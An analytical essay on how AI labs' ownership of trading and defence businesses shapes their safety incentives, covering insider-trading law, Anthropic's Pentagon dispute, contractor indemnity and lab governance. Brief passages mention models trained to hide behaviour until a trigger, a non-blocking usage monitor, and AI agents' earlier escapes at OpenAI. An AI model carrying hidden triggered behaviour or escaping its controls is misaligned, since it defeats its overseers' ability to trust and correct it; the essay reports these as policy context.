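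The strongest objection is probably the revenue a lab would lose by withholding a general model. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so $1 billion of trading profit would equal about 11 days of revenue. A lab wouldn't give up its customers for that. It might for profits like Jane Street's, which were $10.3 billion in the first quarter alone, but Jane Street took decades to build its business.

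A lab could avoid choosing between selling its model and keeping it private by selling the general model and keeping only a version trained for trading. That would do little harm to public safety. If the trading advantage came from the general model itself, the lab would most likely delay its release rather than keep it secret permanently, because such advantages fade. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, let anyone download its Kimi K3 model in 2026, and a J.P. Morgan hedge-fund executive told Hedgeweek that the extra returns from AI would shrink over the next couple of years.

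During such a delay, outsiders couldn't misuse the model, but the public would also know less about it. A safety explanation for the delay would be harder to believe than in biology, because skill at reading company accounts isn't dangerous in the way that skill at designing viruses is.

### DeepSeek gives its models away

The exclusive-edge argument does not easily explain DeepSeek, which belongs to a hedge fund but has published its models for anyone to download. Rival funds can use those models free of charge, so a trading owner does not always prefer secrecy. Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and the fund, High-Flyer, which uses AI to predict markets. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 and started DeepSeek in 2023 as something of a hobby.

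The simplest explanation is that High-Flyer's advantage doesn't come from language models. If it makes its money from models trained on prices, as its American competitors do, it loses little by publishing a language model. Google DeepMind's parent company was in a similar position when it gave away AlphaFold 2, and became more protective once AlphaFold 3 was directly useful for designing drugs. If this explanation is right, DeepSeek might keep a model private if it gave High-Flyer a real advantage.

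Liang gave a different reason in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, where he argued that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects it only briefly and that publishing helps attract talented researchers. This fits a lab that started behind its American rivals and had few paying customers to lose. Publishing also fits a project that a wealthy founder runs as a hobby, and a fund that answered to outside shareholders might have been less willing to do it.

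A more cynical theory is that High-Flyer could profit from publishing. A fund could bet against the shares of companies that depend on expensive AI, then release a cheap model to push the shares down. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, and the investor Bill Ackman publicly wondered whether High-Flyer had bet on the fall. No evidence has emerged that it did. Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* gives reasons to doubt that DeepSeek caused the fall, because its R1 model had come out a week earlier and ran on the same kind of chips. Such a bet would have been very hard to time.

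The theory is still useful because it reverses the usual prediction that an owner who trades shares would keep the model secret. If the owner expects a release to hurt other companies' shares, it wants the release to be cheap, open and unexpected. An open release could be worse for safety than secrecy, since a lab can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and anyone with enough skill can remove its safeguards.

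DeepSeek's example therefore shows that a trading firm doesn't always keep its lab's models secret, but it doesn't show what the firm would do with a model that was valuable for trading. It would help to know whether High-Flyer uses DeepSeek's models before the public gets them.

### Profiting from an announcement

Labs' announcements can now move other companies' share prices. On 23 February 2026 IBM's shares fell by 13.2%, their worst day since 2000, after Anthropic said in a blog post that Claude Code could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM machines run. A trader who had shorted $100 million of IBM shares beforehand would have made about $13 million. *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (Thomas, 2026) also reports that shares in companies such as CrowdStrike and Datadog fell as investors considered Anthropic's new security tool. Nothing suggests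 that Anthropic traded on either announcement.

*Substitutes for Insider Trading* (Ayres and Bankman, 2001) studied companies that use their own secrets to trade other companies' shares, and found that this can distort business decisions. In one example, a risky project would lose a company 10 but let it make 15 by trading a rival's shares. The company goes ahead and gains 5, although the project destroys value and the trading profit comes entirely from the rival's shareholders.

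For an AI lab, the project could be an early release. A lab that expected to lose $10 million by releasing a model before testing was complete would still do so if its trading desk could make $15 million from other companies' falling shares. In the earlier rule for when to release early, trading profits increase the gain without changing the risk to the public.

A lab could also profit from timing its safety disclosures. Suppose its model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, and its trading desk needs three days to bet against the software's maker without moving the share price. If the lab delays disclosure for the desk, every user stays exposed for those three days. Outsiders would probably not notice the delay, because security researchers often wait weeks before publishing a flaw so that the maker can fix it. The desk would also prefer a dramatic announcement to a measured one,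 and might want to delay reassuring results until it had closed its bet.

A trading desk could reduce what a lab loses from its own accidents. A serious accident at one lab would probably lower the share prices of chip makers and other AI companies, so a desk that had bet against them would make money. Ayres and Bankman describe an extreme, theoretical case in which a company bets against another company's shares and then destroys its own factories. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could hardly make a bet large enough to gain overall from an accident, but even a modest bet would weaken the incentive that internalisation is supposed to create.

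A lab doesn't need to own a trading firm to do any of this, since any company can open a brokerage account. A lab that only sells models to hedge funds could also sell one of them advance notice of its announcements. Owning a trading firm adds the staff and capital to make such trades well, and makes a large bet against IBM look like ordinary business. In 2001 Ayres and Bankman guessed that companies didn't trade this way on a large scale. One likely reason is that a company that bet against its customers would soon lose some of them.

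### What American law allows

In the United States, insider trading is illegal only when it breaches a duty. Under *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, this must be a duty of trust or confidence owed to the company whose shares are traded, to that company's shareholders, or to the source of the information. A lab that trades IBM's shares on its own product plans normally owes IBM's shareholders no such duty, and it is the source of the information. Ayres and Bankman conclude that such trading is legal because a company can't deceive itself. They cite a former chief economist of the Securities and Exchange Commission who asked eight securities lawyers about trading in rivals' shares, and all said it was legal.

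The freedom has limits:

- A lab can't use its secrets to trade its own shares, which now matters to Anthropic because its shares trade publicly.
- It can't trade on information that it has promised to keep confidential. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases* covers such duties. They could arise from a contract with a fund like Millennium or from the joint ventures' work inside other companies.
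- It can't lie about a model to move prices, because that would be fraud or market manipulation.
- A contract with another company may, explicitly or by implication, stop it from trading that company's shares. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to supply Claude for IBM's software products.

A lab's employees have less freedom than the lab itself to trade on its secrets. In April 2024 a jury found against Matthew Panuwat, a former executive of the drug company Medivation, for trading shares in another drug company after learning that Pfizer planned to buy Medivation. Thompson Coburn's *Shadow trading verdict a reminder for companies to review insider trading policies* (2024) explains that the regulator relied partly on Medivation's own policy, which barred employees from using its secrets to trade other public companies' shares. So a researcher who bet against IBM before a launch might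 break the law, while the lab could legally make the same bet unless a contract with IBM ruled it out.

European law is probably stricter, because its ban on insider dealing doesn't depend on a breach of duty. Exchanges can also set their own limits. Some prediction markets, where people bet on events, ban anyone with access to inside information about an event from trading on it.

Banks protect confidential information partly through internal barriers, and the American insider trading rule gives companies a defence if the person who made the trade didn't know the secret and the company had reasonable policies to prevent misuse. Another common precaution is to ban trading in a list of affected companies. That would work poorly for a frontier lab, because a general-purpose model might affect almost any company. Ayres and Bankman recommend making companies disclose their policies for trading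 on confidential information, as well as the trades themselves. A useful version for a lab would list the large positions it held just before each major release or safety announcement.

### What financial supervisors could add

Finance does have one advantage for safety, because trading errors are expensive and appear quickly. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A lab that owned Knight would have borne that loss the same morning, whereas Anthropic may wait years to learn whether Claude misjudged a medicine.

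Regulators add to this pressure. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to have controls against faulty orders. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Since 2011 the Federal Reserve has also expected banks to have people who didn't build a model check it before use and monitor it afterwards. That guidance developed around models for lending and pricing, and it is less settled how it should apply to a general-purpose model that changes every few months.

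A lab can face this pressure without owning a finance business. A bank that has to justify its use of Claude will ask Anthropic for evidence, and the resulting tests may benefit other customers. ExodusPoint says it compared leading models in research, operations and software engineering before choosing Claude. Hedgeweek reports that investors now examine how funds use AI before investing, and that one investor said it would not accept a fully autonomous fund. A lab's own trading desk might have to use the lab's model regardless of test results. If the desk traded only the lab's money, it would also have no outside investors to satisfy.

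A lab would come under the most supervision if it bought a bank, because the Federal Reserve also supervises a bank's parent company. But American law generally limits such parents to financial business, so a frontier lab is unlikely to buy an ordinary bank. It could buy a trading firm, whose supervisors would focus more narrowly on whether the model might lose money, break trading rules or disrupt a market. They would have little reason to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

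## Defence: one dominant buyer, secrecy and government protection from liability

In defence, the government is the main customer, whereas the regulators who supervise a trading firm can fine it but don't buy from it. The government can also keep its suppliers' work secret and protect them from lawsuits. Most labs sell to defence ministries but don't own defence businesses, so much of the evidence is about contracts, and the effect of ownership has to be inferred by comparison.

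### SpaceX and xAI

The clearest case of common ownership is SpaceX, which launches military satellites and runs Starshield, a secure satellite network for governments. It acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and that xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. The merger gave SpaceX's other shareholders a stake in xAI's chatbot, Grok, but did not change who controlled it, because Elon Musk already controlled both companies.

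US government agencies provided one-fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That is about $3.7 billion, including civilian work for NASA. SiliconANGLE reports that Starshield won more than $6 billion of multiyear US contracts in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from the Space Force.

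SpaceX's AI revenue is growing faster than the rest of its business. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports AI revenue of $2.56 billion for the quarter, out of a total of $7.81 billion. But much of the AI revenue seems to come from renting computers to a rival lab. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that one unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue. That is about $1.5 billion, or roughly 60% of the AI revenue if the customer paid only for computing.

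So far the group is mostly a conglomerate, but that may be changing. In February 2026 SpaceX and xAI were reportedly competing together in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken commands. If they sold such a product, SpaceX would gain directly from a version of Grok that complied with requests to direct weapons.

SpaceX's investor documents treat AI mainly as a legal and commercial risk. TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* lists disputes over copyright and data privacy. Wang (2026) reports a warning that data centres in space might never be commercially viable. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) describes how Musk's outside activities could also threaten the company's government business. A dispute over Grok could do the same.

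xAI's record of publishing safety tests was uneven before the merger. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card, and published one about six weeks later together with a framework for managing risk. Cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 followed that autumn, covering refusals, dishonesty and knowledge useful for making biological weapons. SpaceX's ownership can't explain the late card for Grok 4, because the merger was still more than six months away.

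### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic has no defence subsidiary, but its dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the best-documented case of a lab refusing a military customer. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that the two sides mostly accept.

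American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for these customers, letting them use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two uses it still banned were lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

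That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

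In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

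On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

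### The government's case

A commander has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during fighting. He also said that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. These complaints rested on the principle, which many people would accept, that elected governments and not companies should decide how an army fights.

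Part of this case failed. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon has a model, the company can't change it, shut it off or see what users ask it, and the government didn't rebut this. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own limits into a future version of Claude. This argument is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. But the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its remaining objection was that it distrusted the company.

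### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on powers under two procurement laws, so the case went to two courts. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. Some of the most damaging evidence was an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, just after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also pointed to the government's interest in working with Anthropic on Mythos. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

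The federal appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime purchasing. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

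On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

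The court had not announced a decision by late November, so going into December the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Lin's ruling still blocked the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) summarises the government's argument that the two designations are separate, so losing in California over one doesn't undo the other.

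### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, with written limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that rested largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also kept its own safety filters and planned to involve engineers with security clearances. After criticism, it tightened the wording on surveillance. In an internal memo, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater".

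xAI agreed the same month to let the military use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose. Google reportedly signed a similar agreement in April. Its contract is said to state that the model isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no veto over lawful operations.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

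| Lab | Defence business under the same owner | Terms for military use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Kept two bans and lost its defence business |
| OpenAI | None | Any lawful use, with limits based largely on law and policy |
| Google DeepMind | Google's cloud business, which sells to the military | Reportedly any lawful use, with no veto |
| xAI | SpaceX | Any lawful use |

The two labs whose owners had other military sales both accepted broad terms, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI did so too, which shows that a lab can accept such terms without owning a defence business. With only four labs to compare, the pattern could also reflect their leaders' politics or how badly each lab wanted the work.

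When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a promise that the military would never use their technology. Grossman and Hart's theory suggests that a promise about how an owner will use its own asset is hard to enforce from inside the company.

### What a refusal costs

An independent drug company that dislikes a lab's terms can take its own business elsewhere, but the US government can also take away business unrelated to the original contract.

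Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would also have cut off Anthropic's computing power, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. SpaceX does too, and Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing, a deal that became public only after Lin had temporarily blocked the ban in March.

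Common ownership gives the buyer more to threaten. Suppose refusing a demand costs a lab its own military contract, c, and creates a probability λ that the government also cancels the group's other sales to it, G. The expected cost of refusing is

c + λG.

For a standalone lab with a contract like Anthropic's, c is at most $100 million a year and G might be small. For xAI, G is SpaceX's $3.7 billion of government revenue. With the same c and a λ of only 5%, the expected cost rises from $100 million to $285 million a year. The calculation uses revenue instead of profit and an invented λ, but it shows why a satellite business could influence the terms on which a lab sells its model. The government also licenses SpaceX's launches, so it could put pressure on the company without cancelling any contracts.

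SpaceX has some power over the government, though. When Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts in June 2025, officials reportedly reviewed them and concluded that most were too important to lose. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" for AI, but it has few for heavy rockets. An owner that the military can't replace might protect its lab from punishment if it wanted to, while a defence business that is easy to replace would only add to G.

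### What classification hides

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were weaker in practice than the dispute over them suggests. The court found that the limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version had a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the contract, Anthropic might never have found out.

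Secrecy also makes it harder for a lab to learn from failures. A drug company that finds Claude misreading its data can report the error to Anthropic, which can then fix it in the next model. A military user may not be allowed to describe a similar failure, or even say that there was one.

Owning a defence business could help here, because its staff would have security clearances and might see failures that the lab would never see as a supplier. But they could share what they saw only with colleagues who also had clearances and a need to know, so the lab's main safety team might learn no more than it would from a customer. An outside evaluator such as METR would also need clearance to examine classified uses, and the government would control what it could publish.

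If the law forbids a lab to disclose results, outsiders can no longer treat its silence as a sign that the results are bad. A lab with a defence business could also cite secrecy to withhold an embarrassing result that wasn't classified, and few people could contradict it.

Congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general can still examine classified programmes and may see things that no civilian evaluator would, but they rarely publish enough for other labs to learn from. The EU's exclusion for purely military systems leaves European regulators with even less to examine.

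### Who pays when a military system fails

The government can also reduce what a contractor loses from an accident. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned, and Boyle's father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if

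1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment met them;
3. the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The third condition preserves part of the safety incentive, because a contractor that hides a known danger loses its protection. But it gives the contractor no reason to look for unknown dangers. For an AI lab, this could discourage testing that finds unexpected behaviour.

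The first condition may make the defence hard for a lab to use, because a standard version of Claude doesn't follow government specifications and nobody can specify a large model's behaviour as precisely as the design of a hatch. A lab would have a better case if it built a special version to the Pentagon's instructions, including instructions to remove particular safeguards. Leaving more design choices to the government could therefore reduce what the lab has to pay if those choices cause harm. Courts haven't settled how the defence applies to general-purpose AI.

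Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government promise to cover a defence contractor's losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks, beyond what the contractor's insurance pays. The standard clause covers losses caused by ordinary carelessness, but not those caused by senior company officials' wilful misconduct or bad faith.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident would cost a lab $2 billion in compensation, and that $50 million of extra testing would cut its probability from 5% to 2%. The testing would save the lab $60 million in compensation on average, which is more than it costs. If the government has promised to pay 90% of the compensation, the saving falls to $6 million and the lab has no financial reason to test. In the earlier rule for when to release a model, this indemnity reduces the expected loss but leaves the gain from release unchanged.

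A government that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to insist on precautions, as an insurer does. It also doesn't have to cover every contractor's liability. The companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange settled veterans' claims for $180 million in 1984, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse two of the companies.

Contractors have these protections whether or not they own a lab, but ownership affects the incentives of whoever decides how much to spend on testing. A lab that sells to an independent weapons maker may have no indemnity of its own, so it could still bear losses itself. If the lab and the weapons maker have the same owner, the person making that decision knows that the government will cover much of the weapons maker's loss.

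### Military testing

Defence buyers set demanding standards. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new model it supplied before approving it for use. They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic didn't run or supervise these tests. Few drug companies or hedge funds check a model so formally. Soldiers whose lives depend on a system also have a strong reason to want it to work.

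Pentagon policy also requires autonomous weapons to go through realistic testing and to let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The policy overlaps with Anthropic's concern about reliability, although the word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon wide discretion.

Recent decisions give some reason to doubt how firmly the Pentagon will apply such standards. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. In July the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, less than a week after Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. Like a financial supervisor, a military buyer has little reason to test whether the civilian version of a model could help a member of the public make a weapon.

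The Pentagon tests what it buys, whoever sells it, so these standards don't favour an integrated lab over an independent supplier. But they mean that owning a defence business doesn't have to make a lab's model less reliable, even if it weakens the lab's limits on how people may use the model.

### Whether a defence lab could have refused

Anthropic could afford to refuse. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would have been about 9% of a year's revenue at the rate Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. Refusing may also have brought it some goodwill. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, and the government's lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen since the dispute began.

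Suppose two labs each earn $30 billion a year and have $25 billion of costs they can't quickly cut. The first gets 10% of its revenue from defence. If it refuses a military request and loses all of that revenue, it still has $27 billion and can pay its bills. The second gets 60% of its revenue from defence, so the same refusal would leave it with $12 billion, less than half of its costs. Its directors could agree with everything Amodei said about autonomous weapons and still conclude that refusing would destroy the company.

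The second lab might never have reached that point. A company that earned most of its money from the military would probably have hired people and attracted investors who were comfortable with military uses, so it would have had fewer limits to defend. Anthropic had already dropped many of its restrictions for defence customers before the dispute began, when those customers supplied only a small part of its revenue.

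## Separating safety decisions from the downstream business

A lab faces pressure when its drug unit wants a safeguard lifted, though less than a lab that depended on military income would face. One remedy is to give the decision to people who don't gain from it. The weakest forms of this remedy only limit who may talk to whom inside the company, and the strictest bars the lab from owning the business.

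### Information barriers

Information barriers are rules that stop staff in one part of a company from sharing information with another part or influencing its decisions. A lab with a drug business needs them to keep customers' data away from its own drug scientists, and to stop those scientists from pressuring the staff who set the safeguards. For example, the lab could require a chemist who wants an exception to the safeguards to apply through a compliance officer, who would remove any mention of the project's commercial value before an evaluator saw the request.

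Barriers change what people know and whom they can lobby, but not what the lab earns. In the earlier safeguard example, refusing the exception still costs the owner $20 million, and the chief executive, who sits above the barrier, knows it. Similarly, a barrier between Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs would not keep a drug programme's needs from Demis Hassabis, who runs both.

A strict barrier could also do harm. Ownership improves safety partly because news of the model's failures reaches people who can fix them, so the rules would have to allow error reports through but block commercial plans.

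### Pay and reporting lines

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, as when teachers paid for test scores neglect what the tests leave out. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary. It can also put the two types of work in separate jobs, so that bonuses for one don't draw effort away from the other.

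A lab can count how many requests an evaluator clears in a week, but it can't count the dangers the evaluator would have found by looking longer. A bonus for clearing the drug unit's requests quickly would therefore lead even an honest evaluator to search less thoroughly for dangers. Under the theory, the lab would do better to pay the evaluator a fixed salary, have someone outside the drug unit manage them, and give the queue of requests to someone else.

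Labs also pay their staff in shares, but shares in the whole company give safety staff little reason to favour a single downstream business. Anthropic's expected valuation was $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* At that value, an exception worth $30 million to the drug unit would add only $100 to a safety manager's $5 million holding. If the manager owned 0.1% of the drug unit, the gain would be $30,000. Shares in the whole company do give safety staff a reason to favour releasing a major model, but they would have the same reason at a lab with no downstream business.

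### What happened when banks tried this

Investment banks earn fees from companies that want to sell shares, and also employ analysts who advise investors which shares to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, comparing analysts at the bank that managed each sale with analysts at other banks.

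The managing banks' analysts issued about 50% more buy recommendations than other analysts. Shares they recommended had fallen by an average of 1.6% in the month before the recommendation, while those that other analysts recommended had risen by 4.1%, which suggests that the banks were supporting the share prices of struggling clients. Over the following year, the managing banks' recommendations did about 18 percentage points worse than those of other analysts. Investors discounted the managing banks' advice, but not by enough.

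In 2003 ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges over conflicted research. They also had to give analysts separate reporting lines, stop tying analysts' pay to investment banking revenue, and keep analysts out of efforts to win clients. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan et al., 2009) found that after this settlement and related rules, analysts were no longer more likely than other analysts to be optimistic about their own bank's clients. However, they were still reluctant to be pessimistic about those clients, and recommendations overall became less informative to investors.

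The penalties seem to have mattered more than the written rules. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that analyst bias fell substantially at the banks that had settled but persisted at other banks, although new industry rules applied to them too. A lab that adopted similar rules voluntarily would be more like the banks that had not settled.

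An older case seems to point the other way. In 1933 the Glass-Steagall Act largely barred American commercial banks from underwriting securities (bringing them to market for the companies that issue them). Critics feared that a bank would help a failing borrower sell bonds to the public so that the borrower could repay the bank's loan. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, matched bonds that commercial banks' securities affiliates had underwritten in the 1920s with similar bonds underwritten by independent investment banks. The bonds the affiliates underwrote defaulted no more often than the others, and if anything less often.

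These results probably differ for two reasons. Bond buyers in the 1920s knew about the conflict of interest and could demand a lower price, so banks had reason to stick to larger, better-known companies. Default is also easy to observe, whereas an analyst's bad advice can look like an honest mistake.

Kroszner and Rajan's later paper, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1997), supports the first explanation. Banks got lower prices for bonds they underwrote through an internal department than through a separate affiliate, even though the departments' bonds seemed to be of higher quality. Buyers also trusted affiliates more if their boards were more independent. Banks increasingly chose affiliates, although no law required them to.

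Customers can press a lab to make its models reliable by paying less for unreliable ones, because a drug company eventually finds out whether a model's predictions were right. Few outsiders can check a lab's judgement that a model falls just short of giving serious help to a weapon maker, just as few can check an analyst's recommendation. The people endangered by a wrong judgement also aren't customers, so they can't respond by paying less. Separating safety decisions from the business inside a lab will therefore probably need outside enforcement where public safety most depends on it.

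### Bodies that can overrule management

Because the chief executive sits above any internal barrier, some labs have created bodies that can overrule the chief executive.

**Anthropic.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), it can also remove those directors but has no vote on general shareholder matters. It doesn't normally decide on releases. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate.

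The board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other companies' AI already poses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a lower bar, requiring approval if the decision rests even partly on that argument, which would give the Trust a say more often. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly.

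Otherwise the Trust's main power is to replace directors, which is slow and depends on having its own directors in place. In early October, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors it had elected and three it had not. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote.

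The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that the committee's members in late October were Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Any drug company might benefit from looser biology safeguards, so a committee can be independent of the lab's downstream business and still share the interests of that business's industry.

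Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma reports that they can sue only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, a stake that would probably cost around $100 billion at Anthropic's expected valuation. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

**OpenAI.** The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has stronger powers over releases than Anthropic's Trust. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee oversees how OpenAI and the affiliates it controls develop and deploy models, so its oversight would probably cover a wholly owned drug company, but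 it would not cover a joint venture that OpenAI didn't control.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' profits. This rule directly addresses the incentive that ownership creates, since a director couldn't properly defend a looser safeguard by citing a drug unit's earnings. The director could still argue for the looser safeguard on the grounds that a new medicine would benefit humanity.

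The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Kolter said the committee's requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted.

The committee's power over internal use is less certain. It has the right to approve the company's safety and security actions, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets those words. It also isn't public whether the committee knew about the agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face, or whether it reviewed the Pentagon contract. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company.

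The Foundation isn't fully independent of the company's profits either. It owns 26% of the company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, are the exceptions. Two other recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers, so directors can have downstream interests even when the lab owns no downstream business.

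Alphabet's board can stop a Google DeepMind release, end internal use of a model or overrule Isomorphic Labs. But it has no special duty to put safety first, and it answers to shareholders who profit from both businesses. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google reportedly ended the talks in 2021.

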